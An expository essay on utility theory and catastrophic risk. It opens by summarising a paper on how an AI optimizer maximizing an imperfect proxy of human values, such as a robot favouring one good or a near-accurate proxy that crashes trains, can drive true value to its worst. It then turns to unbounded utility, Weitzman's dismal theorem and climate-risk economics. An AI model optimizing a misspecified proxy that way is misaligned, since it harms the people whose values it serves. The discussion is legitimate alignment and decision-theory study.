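*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* defines catastrophe without unbounded loss. It calls a proxy η-catastrophic if, for any initial probabilities of states and any method of optimization, average human value ends up at η or below as the optimizer's power grows without limit. η must lie between the worst and best values available in the world, and if it equals the worst, the proxy is simply called catastrophic. Because catastrophe is defined relative to these two values, it can be total even if they differ by only one unit.

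The paper proves that an η-catastrophic proxy that includes every attribute exists exactly when some efficient state is worth η or less. The theorem assumes that the feasible combinations of attributes form a bounded set, and that true utility and the proxy are both continuous and rise with every attribute.

A proxy that rises with every attribute must peak at an efficient state, because at any other state it could still increase. Conversely, for any efficient state, the paper constructs an increasing function whose contour line touches the feasible set only at that state. This function is a proxy that peaks there, so some proxy peaks at even the worst efficient state.

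Quite ordinary proxies can have the same effect as this construction. Suppose true utility is √x + √y, the budget is 100, and the robot maximizes x + 0.99y. The proxy includes both goods and weights them almost equally, but a unit of budget always adds slightly more to it when spent on x, so the robot ends with x = 100 and y = 0. True utility there is 10, the lowest of any efficient state, compared with 14.14 at the even split. The proxy fails because it is linear, so y never becomes more valuable to the robot as it becomes scarcer.

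The robot doesn't reach the worst state, which has neither good and is worth 0. It could do so only if the feasible set contained a state that no other state matches or beats on every attribute, and that does not itself match or beat any other state on every attribute. If the person had to spend the whole budget, the state with x = 100 and y = 0 would be such a state. The paper describes feasible sets with such a state as possible but not very natural, and says the same of sets in which no proxy that includes every attribute can do even partial harm. The paper's condition also survives a change of scale. If we apply a continuous increasing function to both true utility and η, the same proxies do the same harm.

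Two other results in the paper concern proxies that agree with human values almost everywhere. In the first, value functions are continuous and run from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, which fixes the otherwise arbitrary zero and unit. Training guarantees that, for a state drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that the proxy differs from the true value by more than some tolerance is below some limit. However small the tolerance and the limit, a catastrophic proxy can meet this guarantee. The proof constructs one by adding to the true value function a thin spike that reaches 1 at the worst state. The spike can be narrow enough to stay within the limit, but a strong enough optimizer will end up on it. The second result covers worlds with finitely many states, illustrated with a railway junction. Human value is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for three settings of two switches, and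 0 for the fourth, which makes two trains crash. A proxy that matches the first three values but gives the crash 1.0 disagrees on one state in four, and an optimizer that maximizes it crashes the trains.

If the proxy were within α of true value at every state, the state it ranks highest would be worth at most 2α less than the best one, since the proxy could be off by at most α at each of the two. The spike is possible because the test limits how often the functions disagree, and a state can be rare in the test and still be where the robot ends up.

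*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* states that none of these results shows how likely a bad proxy is. It predicts that the most natural proxies will be well aligned if the agreement test is strict. Estimating the chance of catastrophe would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. One candidate gives simpler functions more probability, but simplicity depends on the choice of reference computer, which can make the probability of a given function arbitrarily large or small.

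### Scales that choices determine

A defender of the 2020 result can reply that we cannot freely replace ln(xy) with xy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, choices between gambles fix a utility scale except for its zero and unit. So xy and ln(xy) describe two people who rank states alike but accept different gambles. Neth's own proof shows that changes of zero and unit preserve compactness, so for a person whose gambles follow ln(xy), unbounded loss is a fact about their preferences, not about notation.

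This reply resolves the worry about arbitrary rescaling. It does not answer the objection that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower bound, but it makes that a dispute about what people are like.

The model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell contains no gambles, so the defender has to add them. Neth suggests treating each attribute as its average amount under a gamble, so that a coin toss between no food and 100 units of food counts as 50 units for certain. But gambles treated this way can't determine the scale, because every increasing rescaling of U ranks them the same way. The defender needs the average utility of the possible outcomes, not the utility of the average outcome.

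Trade-offs can determine a utility scale without any gambles. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sufficient condition for compactness assumes that utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, and Fishburn (2018), in *Utility Theory and Decision Theory*, lists additivity among the conditions that make a utility function cardinal. For the person who ranks states by xy, raising x from 1 to 2 exactly makes up for lowering y from 2 to 1, and so does raising x from 2 to 4. If utility is a sum, the two increases in x must add the same amount. Every doubling of x therefore raises utility by the same amount, and by the same reasoning every halving of y lowers it by the same amount. Since y can be halved without end, utility falls without bound. The only additive scale for this ranking is log x + log y, up to the choice of zero and unit.

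The additive scale and the gambling scale can differ. A person could trade x for y as described and still evaluate gambles by the average of xy. The harm from the robot would then be unlimited on the additive scale but at most 2,500 units on the gambling scale. Deciding whether to run a robot that might have an incomplete proxy is itself a gamble, so the gambling scale is the relevant one. Trade-offs between goods therefore cannot establish that the loss is unbounded on that scale.

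## What minus infinity implies for choices under risk

Suppose Karim's budgeting program would double his income, but there is a one-in-a-billion chance that its objective omits food and that it will cut his food to nothing. If having no food is worth minus infinity to him, then switching the program on is also worth minus infinity, because a billionth of minus infinity is still minus infinity. He has to refuse, however small the chance and however large the gain.

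### The continuity axiom

The method that von Neumann and Morgenstern used to measure utility excludes such a person. One of its axioms, continuity, concerns any three outcomes where A is better than B and B is better than C. It requires some chance p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which a lottery that gives A with chance p and C otherwise is exactly as good as B. When all three utilities are finite, that chance is

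p = [u(B) − u(C)] / [u(A) − u(C)].

If C is worth minus infinity, every lottery with p below 1 is also worth minus infinity, and so is worse than B. At p = 1 the lottery is A, which is better than B. No value of p makes the two equal, so we can't place C on a cardinal scale by asking Karim about gambles. Calling its utility minus infinity only means that he would never accept any chance of C in exchange for anything.

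Giving starvation a utility of minus infinity also ranks gambles badly. A 1% chance of starving and a 99% chance of starving both have an average utility of minus infinity, yet Karim surely prefers the first. He could fix this by always choosing the option with the lowest chance of starving and using utility only to break ties. But nearly every choice slightly changes his chance of an early death. If he applied the same rule to death, he would never drive to a concert, however good the music, because driving there is riskier than staying at home.

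### Approaching minus infinity without reaching it

The logarithm has no value at zero, but if Karim always has at least a little food, each outcome has a finite utility and continuity holds for any three of them. Suppose he can choose between €20 a day for certain and a gamble that usually gives him €100 but sometimes almost nothing. The table shows the highest chance of the bad outcome he would accept.

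| Bad outcome | 2√c | ln c | −1/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 56% | 17% | 0.04% |
| A hundred-millionth of a cent | 55% | 5.8% | 0.0000000004% |
| Nothing | 55% | none | none |

With logarithmic utility, the chance of a bad outcome that Karim will accept shrinks as the outcome gets worse, but it stays above zero as long as the outcome leaves a positive amount.

A gamble with infinitely many possible outcomes can again have an average utility of minus infinity. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and gives Karim e^(−2^n) units of food if the first head comes on toss n. With logarithmic utility, the possible utilities are −2, −4, −8 and so on, with chances of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Each possible toss adds −1 to the average, so the average is minus infinity even though Karim always gets some food. If this gamble replaces outcome C, continuity fails again.

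This bet is the reverse of the one that puzzled Bernoulli, which had an infinite expected gain. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, recounts that Karl Menger showed in 1934 that a bet of this kind exists for every unbounded utility function. Ranking all possible gambles by average utility therefore requires a utility function with both an upper and a lower limit.

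In 1974 Kenneth Arrow proposed a weaker requirement, that a person should be able to rank every gamble whose average payoff is finite. He proved that an increasing, concave utility function meets this requirement if it is bounded below. A concave function lies on or below its tangent lines, so if the average payoff is finite, average utility cannot be plus infinity. Since utility never falls below its value at zero, average utility cannot be minus infinity either. The lower bound is also necessary, because the reversed coin bet has a finite average payoff. Among CRRA functions, only those with γ below 1 are bounded below. Arrow also showed that these gambles can still be ranked when utility has an infinite slope at zero.

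The argument assumes that people should be able to rank gambles with infinitely many outcomes, which a defender of logarithmic utility can reject. If a unit of food contains 10^24 molecules, the coin bet cannot deliver the prize for a sixth toss, because e^(−64) of a unit is less than one molecule. If the smallest prize is one molecule, the bet's average utility is about −6.7. But the defender still has to assign a utility to having no food, and any finite value gives utility a lower bound.

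### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman found a case in which infinity arises from an ordinary forecasting problem. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considered a society that consumes 1 unit now and an uncertain amount c in about two centuries, after any damage from climate change. Utility is CRRA with curvature γ. He asked how much present consumption the society would give up, per unit, for a small and certain addition to future consumption. The answer is

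β × the average of c^(−γ),

where β is the weight on future utility. The average of c^(−γ) is the expected marginal utility of future consumption.

Let y = ln c, so that c^(−γ) = e^(−γy). If y follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, expected marginal utility is e^(−γm + γ²s²/2), which is finite but grows very fast with s. With γ = 2 and m = 1, it is 0.22 when s is ½, 1 when s is 1, 403 when s is 2, and about 9 million when s is 3.

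In Weitzman's model, people don't know s and estimate it from n past observations. They start with a prior, a set of initial weights on the possible values of s, proportional to s^(−k). After n observations, the weight on a large s falls like s^(−(n+k)). Averaging over all values of s turns the normal distribution of y into a Student t distribution. The two are almost alike in the middle, but the probability of an extreme outcome falls like a power of y under the Student t and much faster under the normal. Since e^(−γy) grows exponentially as y falls, it eventually outgrows any power, so expected marginal utility is infinite for any finite n, however much data people collect. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

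Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, illustrates how much the tail matters by comparing two distributions for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both have a median of 3 °C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5 °C, but the chance of more than 10 °C is 1.4% under the fat-tailed distribution and about one in 1.4 million under the normal distribution.

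Millner points out that the fat tail comes from the choice of prior, and that a standard alternative prior falls exponentially. He counts the resulting distribution as thin-tailed. But when y is normal for a given s, expected marginal utility is still infinite, because e^(γ²s²/2) grows faster than the exponential prior falls.

The infinity comes from very small amounts of consumption. Suppose γ = 2 and y has a Student t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom and a scale of 1. As consumption falls from a tenth of its typical level to about two millionths of it, each further step down in y adds less to expected marginal utility than the one before. Below that level, each step adds more than the one before. For someone who typically consumes €50 a day, the turning point is about a hundredth of a cent a day, far below anything in economists' data.

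### What depends on curvature

Expected marginal utility is infinite for every positive γ, so the dismal theorem requires only that utility have an infinite slope at zero. The table shows that expected utility, the average of utility itself, behaves differently.

| | γ = ½ | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected marginal utility, Student t | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Expected utility, Student t | +∞ | finite | −∞ |
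| Expected utility, any chance of exactly zero and otherwise moderate consumption | finite | −∞ | −∞ |

With γ = 2, utility is −e^(−y), whose magnitude grows faster than the tail thins, just as marginal utility does, so expected utility is minus infinity. With γ = ½, the bad outcomes do limited harm, but equally unlikely outcomes of enormous wealth make expected utility infinite. With the logarithm, utility is y itself, and its average is m because the distribution is symmetric, provided the Student t distribution has more than one degree of freedom. A society with logarithmic utility would therefore be indifferent between Weitzman's risky future and a certain consumption of e^m, yet it would place infinite value on the first certain unit of future consumption.

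The last row of the table covers consumption of exactly zero. Millner notes that any positive chance of zero consumption makes welfare diverge if γ is at least 1 when consumption is near zero.

### How much to sacrifice

An infinite marginal value does not mean that a society should give up everything. Millner credits this objection to John Horowitz and Andreas Lange and to Larry Karp. Suppose there is a 1% chance that future consumption will be zero, and otherwise it will be 1, the same as today. The society weights both periods equally and can move consumption to the future with certainty. It should move 4% of present consumption if utility is 2√c, 7% if it is ln c and 13% if it is −1/c. If the chance of zero is one in a million, the shares are 0.01%, 0.07% and 0.6%. In all six cases, the marginal value of moving consumption is infinite at first but falls quickly once the worst outcome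 is above zero.

Millner replies that nobody can transfer consumption to the future with certainty, least of all by cutting emissions, which only makes bad outcomes less likely. If γ is at least 1 and every policy leaves some chance of zero consumption, welfare is minus infinity under all of them, whether that chance is 1% or one in a million.

He also works out when the trouble arises without exact zeros. Suppose that at high temperatures T consumption falls like T^(−d) and the probability density of T falls like T^(−g). Then expected utility is finite only if

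g > 1 + d(γ − 1).

A simple model of climate feedbacks gives g = 2. If d is 2, as in Nordhaus's DICE model, γ must be below 1.5 for expected utility to be finite, and 1.5 is Groom and Maddison's central estimate for Britain. If d is 6.7, a figure Millner takes from Weitzman, γ must be below 1.15. With logarithmic utility, expected utility is finite whatever d is. So a small difference in the estimate of γ can determine whether economists can calculate a policy's value.

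### Nordhaus's objections

Nordhaus replied to Weitzman in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2011). An earlier draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010), identifies two premises that Weitzman's theorem needs, both of which Nordhaus doubts. The first is that utility falls to minus infinity, or marginal utility rises to infinity, as consumption nears zero. The second is that very low consumption is likely enough.

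To challenge the first premise, he imagines that a killer asteroid might hit the Earth and that deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. With CRRA utility and γ above 1, society should pay whether the chance of a collision is 10^(−10), 10^(−20) or 10^(−1,000,000). He thinks no society would do this, and suggests that near-zero consumption is extremely but not infinitely bad. His objection is to the utility function, not the mathematics, and it applies the continuity axiom to a concrete case.

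To test the second premise, Nordhaus collected data on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods, and by more than half in 1.1%. He fitted a power law to the declines, in which the chance that output falls to a fraction x of its earlier level, or lower, is proportional to x^k. Under such a law, expected marginal utility is infinite if γ is at least k, and expected utility is minus infinity if γ is at least k + 1. His estimate of k is about 4.2 for all disasters and 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. (Nordhaus puts the threshold for marginal utility one unit higher, because he uses k as the power in the density instead of the cumulative chance.) Estimates of γ between 1.2 and 1.5 are below all these thresholds.

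This is decent evidence about how often economies collapse, but the theorem concerns consumption close to zero. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia's collapse, and the Liberians in the data were still consuming something. Wars and price shocks that hit single countries, while others could send aid, are also an imperfect guide to a disaster that affects every country.

### Putting a limit on marginal utility

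The economist Robert Pindyck accepts that the tail may be fat and changes the utility function. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010; journal version 2011), he argues that marginal utility should become very large but not infinite as consumption nears zero, since zero consumption usually means death.

In his model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption from 1 to 1/(1 + T), so 10 °C destroys 91% of it. With γ = 2, marginal utility is (1 + T)². He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of T, each with about a 10% chance of 4.5 °C or more. Expected marginal utility is 13 under the first and infinite under the second. He then assumes that marginal utility stops rising at some point. The table applies his formulas to several such points.

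| Marginal utility stops rising when consumption falls to | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 14% of normal | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 9% of normal | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 1% of normal | 13.0 | 63 |
| 0.1% of normal | 13.0 | 298 |
| never | 13.0 | ∞ |

With a strict limit, the thin-tailed distribution gives the stronger case for cutting emissions, because it puts more probability on moderately bad outcomes. Pindyck concludes that whether the tail is fat does not by itself settle what to do. The lower rows support Weitzman, though, because the finite number that replaces the infinity depends heavily on where the limit is.

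Weitzman (2009) argued in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* that any device for removing the infinity leaves a large number that is sensitive to the device's details. He added that Nordhaus's own models use CRRA utility.

Weitzman's original paper has its own limit, which he derived from the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of dying. If 10,000 people each pay €300 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they pay €3 million and expect to prevent one death, so the value of a statistical life is €3 million. If each consumes €30,000 a year, that is 100 years' consumption, which Weitzman considers the right order of magnitude.

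Let V be this value as a multiple of normal consumption, and let D be the level of consumption, as a share of normal, at which life becomes as bad as death. A small risk q of death costs q·[u(1) − u(D)] in utility. Since marginal utility at normal consumption is 1, a person needs q·V in extra consumption to make up for it. So V = u(1) − u(D), and with CRRA utility and γ above 1,

D = [1 + (γ − 1)·V]^(−1/(γ−1)).

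With γ = 2 and V = 100, D is about 1% of normal consumption. Weitzman thinks V should be much higher for a catastrophe that ends civilization. With V = 1,000, D is 0.1%. These two levels of D are in the third and fourth rows of the table, so raising V tenfold raises expected marginal utility from 63 to 298 in Pindyck's fat-tailed case.

The formal version of the dismal theorem states that expected marginal utility grows without limit as V does, however many observations there are. Weitzman calculates that with V = 1,000 and γ = 2, a society should give up 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With V = 100, the figure is 33%. He admits that an estimate of V for such a catastrophe could at best be right to within a factor of ten, which is how much these two values of V differ.

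Millner prefers to replace CRRA utility with a broader family that includes the shifted logarithm ln(c + t). With a positive t, both averages are finite in the cases that worried Weitzman. Millner points out that someone still has to choose t, and that this choice determines how bad a catastrophe is, which he considers an ethical and empirical question.

### Setting death at zero

In 2007 Robert Hall and Charles Jones, who were studying why rich countries spend so much on health, used the utility function

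u(c) = b + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

with the utility of death set at zero. Here b is a constant in the utility function, not a physical floor. Weitzman says that his own function is essentially identical. Death serves as the privileged zero that an ordinary cardinal scale lacks, and b measures how much better life at normal consumption is than death. If death is not among the outcomes, b has no effect on choices.

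With V = 100 and γ = 2, the function is 101 − 1/c, where normal consumption is 1. Utility is 100 at normal consumption and zero, the same as death, at 1/101 of it. If normal consumption is €50 a day, a person would rather die than live on less than about 50 cents. At 5 cents a day utility is −899, so the loss compared with normal life is about ten times the loss from dying. The loss grows without limit as consumption nears zero. Weitzman puts a lower bound on utility by assuming that anyone who consumes less than D dies and gets zero.

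The threshold depends heavily on γ. With V still at 100 and γ = 1.5, it is only about 2 cents a day, which nobody can live on. With logarithmic utility, D is e^(−100) of normal consumption, or about 10^(−44). That is far less than one molecule of food, so every physically possible life is better than death under this utility function.

The function also limits the risks a person will take for gain. When γ = 2, utility can't exceed 101 even with unlimited wealth, so a person with a normal life worth 100 will not accept a chance of death above 1% for any amount of money. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, and a person would accept a 2.2% chance of death for ten times normal consumption and 12% for a million times. The difference matters when the gains are enormous. In 2024, Jones used this kind of utility to weigh faster growth from AI against the risk of human extinction.

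### What accepted risks of death show

If the utility of death were minus infinity, the value of a statistical life would be infinite, and nobody would take a more dangerous job for higher pay or drive anywhere for pleasure. People do both, so they treat their own deaths as finitely bad. Workers who demand extra pay for dangerous jobs are not ignoring the risk, because they have put a price on it. Refusing a large risk at any price is not evidence that death has a utility of minus infinity, because the person with γ = 2 refuses every risk above 1% and has a finite utility for death.

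If running out of food means dying, this evidence counts strongly against the claim that running out is infinitely bad. It is less informative about long survival in misery, which the Hall–Jones function can rank far below death. To conclude that there is a limit to how bad such a life can be, we need a further premise, such as that the person would soon die or could choose to die.

The evidence also comes from risks that people face individually, while everybody else survives. If each of 8 billion people has an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying, about 8,000 will die. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-a-million chance that all 8 billion die together. Each person's own risk is the same, so adding up what people would pay to remove their own risks gives the same total in both cases. But the second risk also threatens all later generations, and wages and insurance premiums don't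 reflect that loss. For this reason Weitzman wants V to be much larger for civilization than for one person, and Pindyck allows the limit on marginal utility to be a large multiple of the value of a statistical life.

Societies' behaviour gives a little evidence about shared risks. Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* describes two observations by Nordhaus. He points out that physicists go on running particle colliders despite reporting a tiny chance that these will destroy the Earth. He also notes that the United States spent only $4 million a year on tracking asteroids, although each year there is a 1 in 100 million chance that one as large as the dinosaurs' killer will hit the Earth. Such spending is incompatible with an infinite value for survival. With V = 100, Americans should pay about a millionth of their yearly consumption to remove the asteroid risk, or roughly $10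 million if they consume $10 trillion. Actual spending is within the range that ordinary concern for one's own life would justify. This suggests that governments give little extra weight to the loss of everybody at once, but that may reflect neglect rather than a considered judgment.

Millner shows that social welfare can be unbounded below even if every individual's utility is bounded. For example, suppose that starvation has a utility of −2 for half of the population, −4 for a quarter, −8 for an eighth and so on. Each group adds −1 to the average, so in an infinite population the average is minus infinity. A population of 8 billion has only about 33 such groups, so the average is about −33, but a tiny minority with extreme preferences still contributes as much to the total as the half of humanity that minds starvation least.

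Extinction raises a further problem because people who never exist have no level of consumption, not even zero. Weitzman and his critics implicitly judge a society by the average utility of its members, and an empty world has no average. Millner recommends critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed level from each person's utility and adds up the results, counting nothing for people who never live. The loss from extinction is then finite if the number of future people and their utilities are finite, but its size depends on how many people would otherwise have lived.
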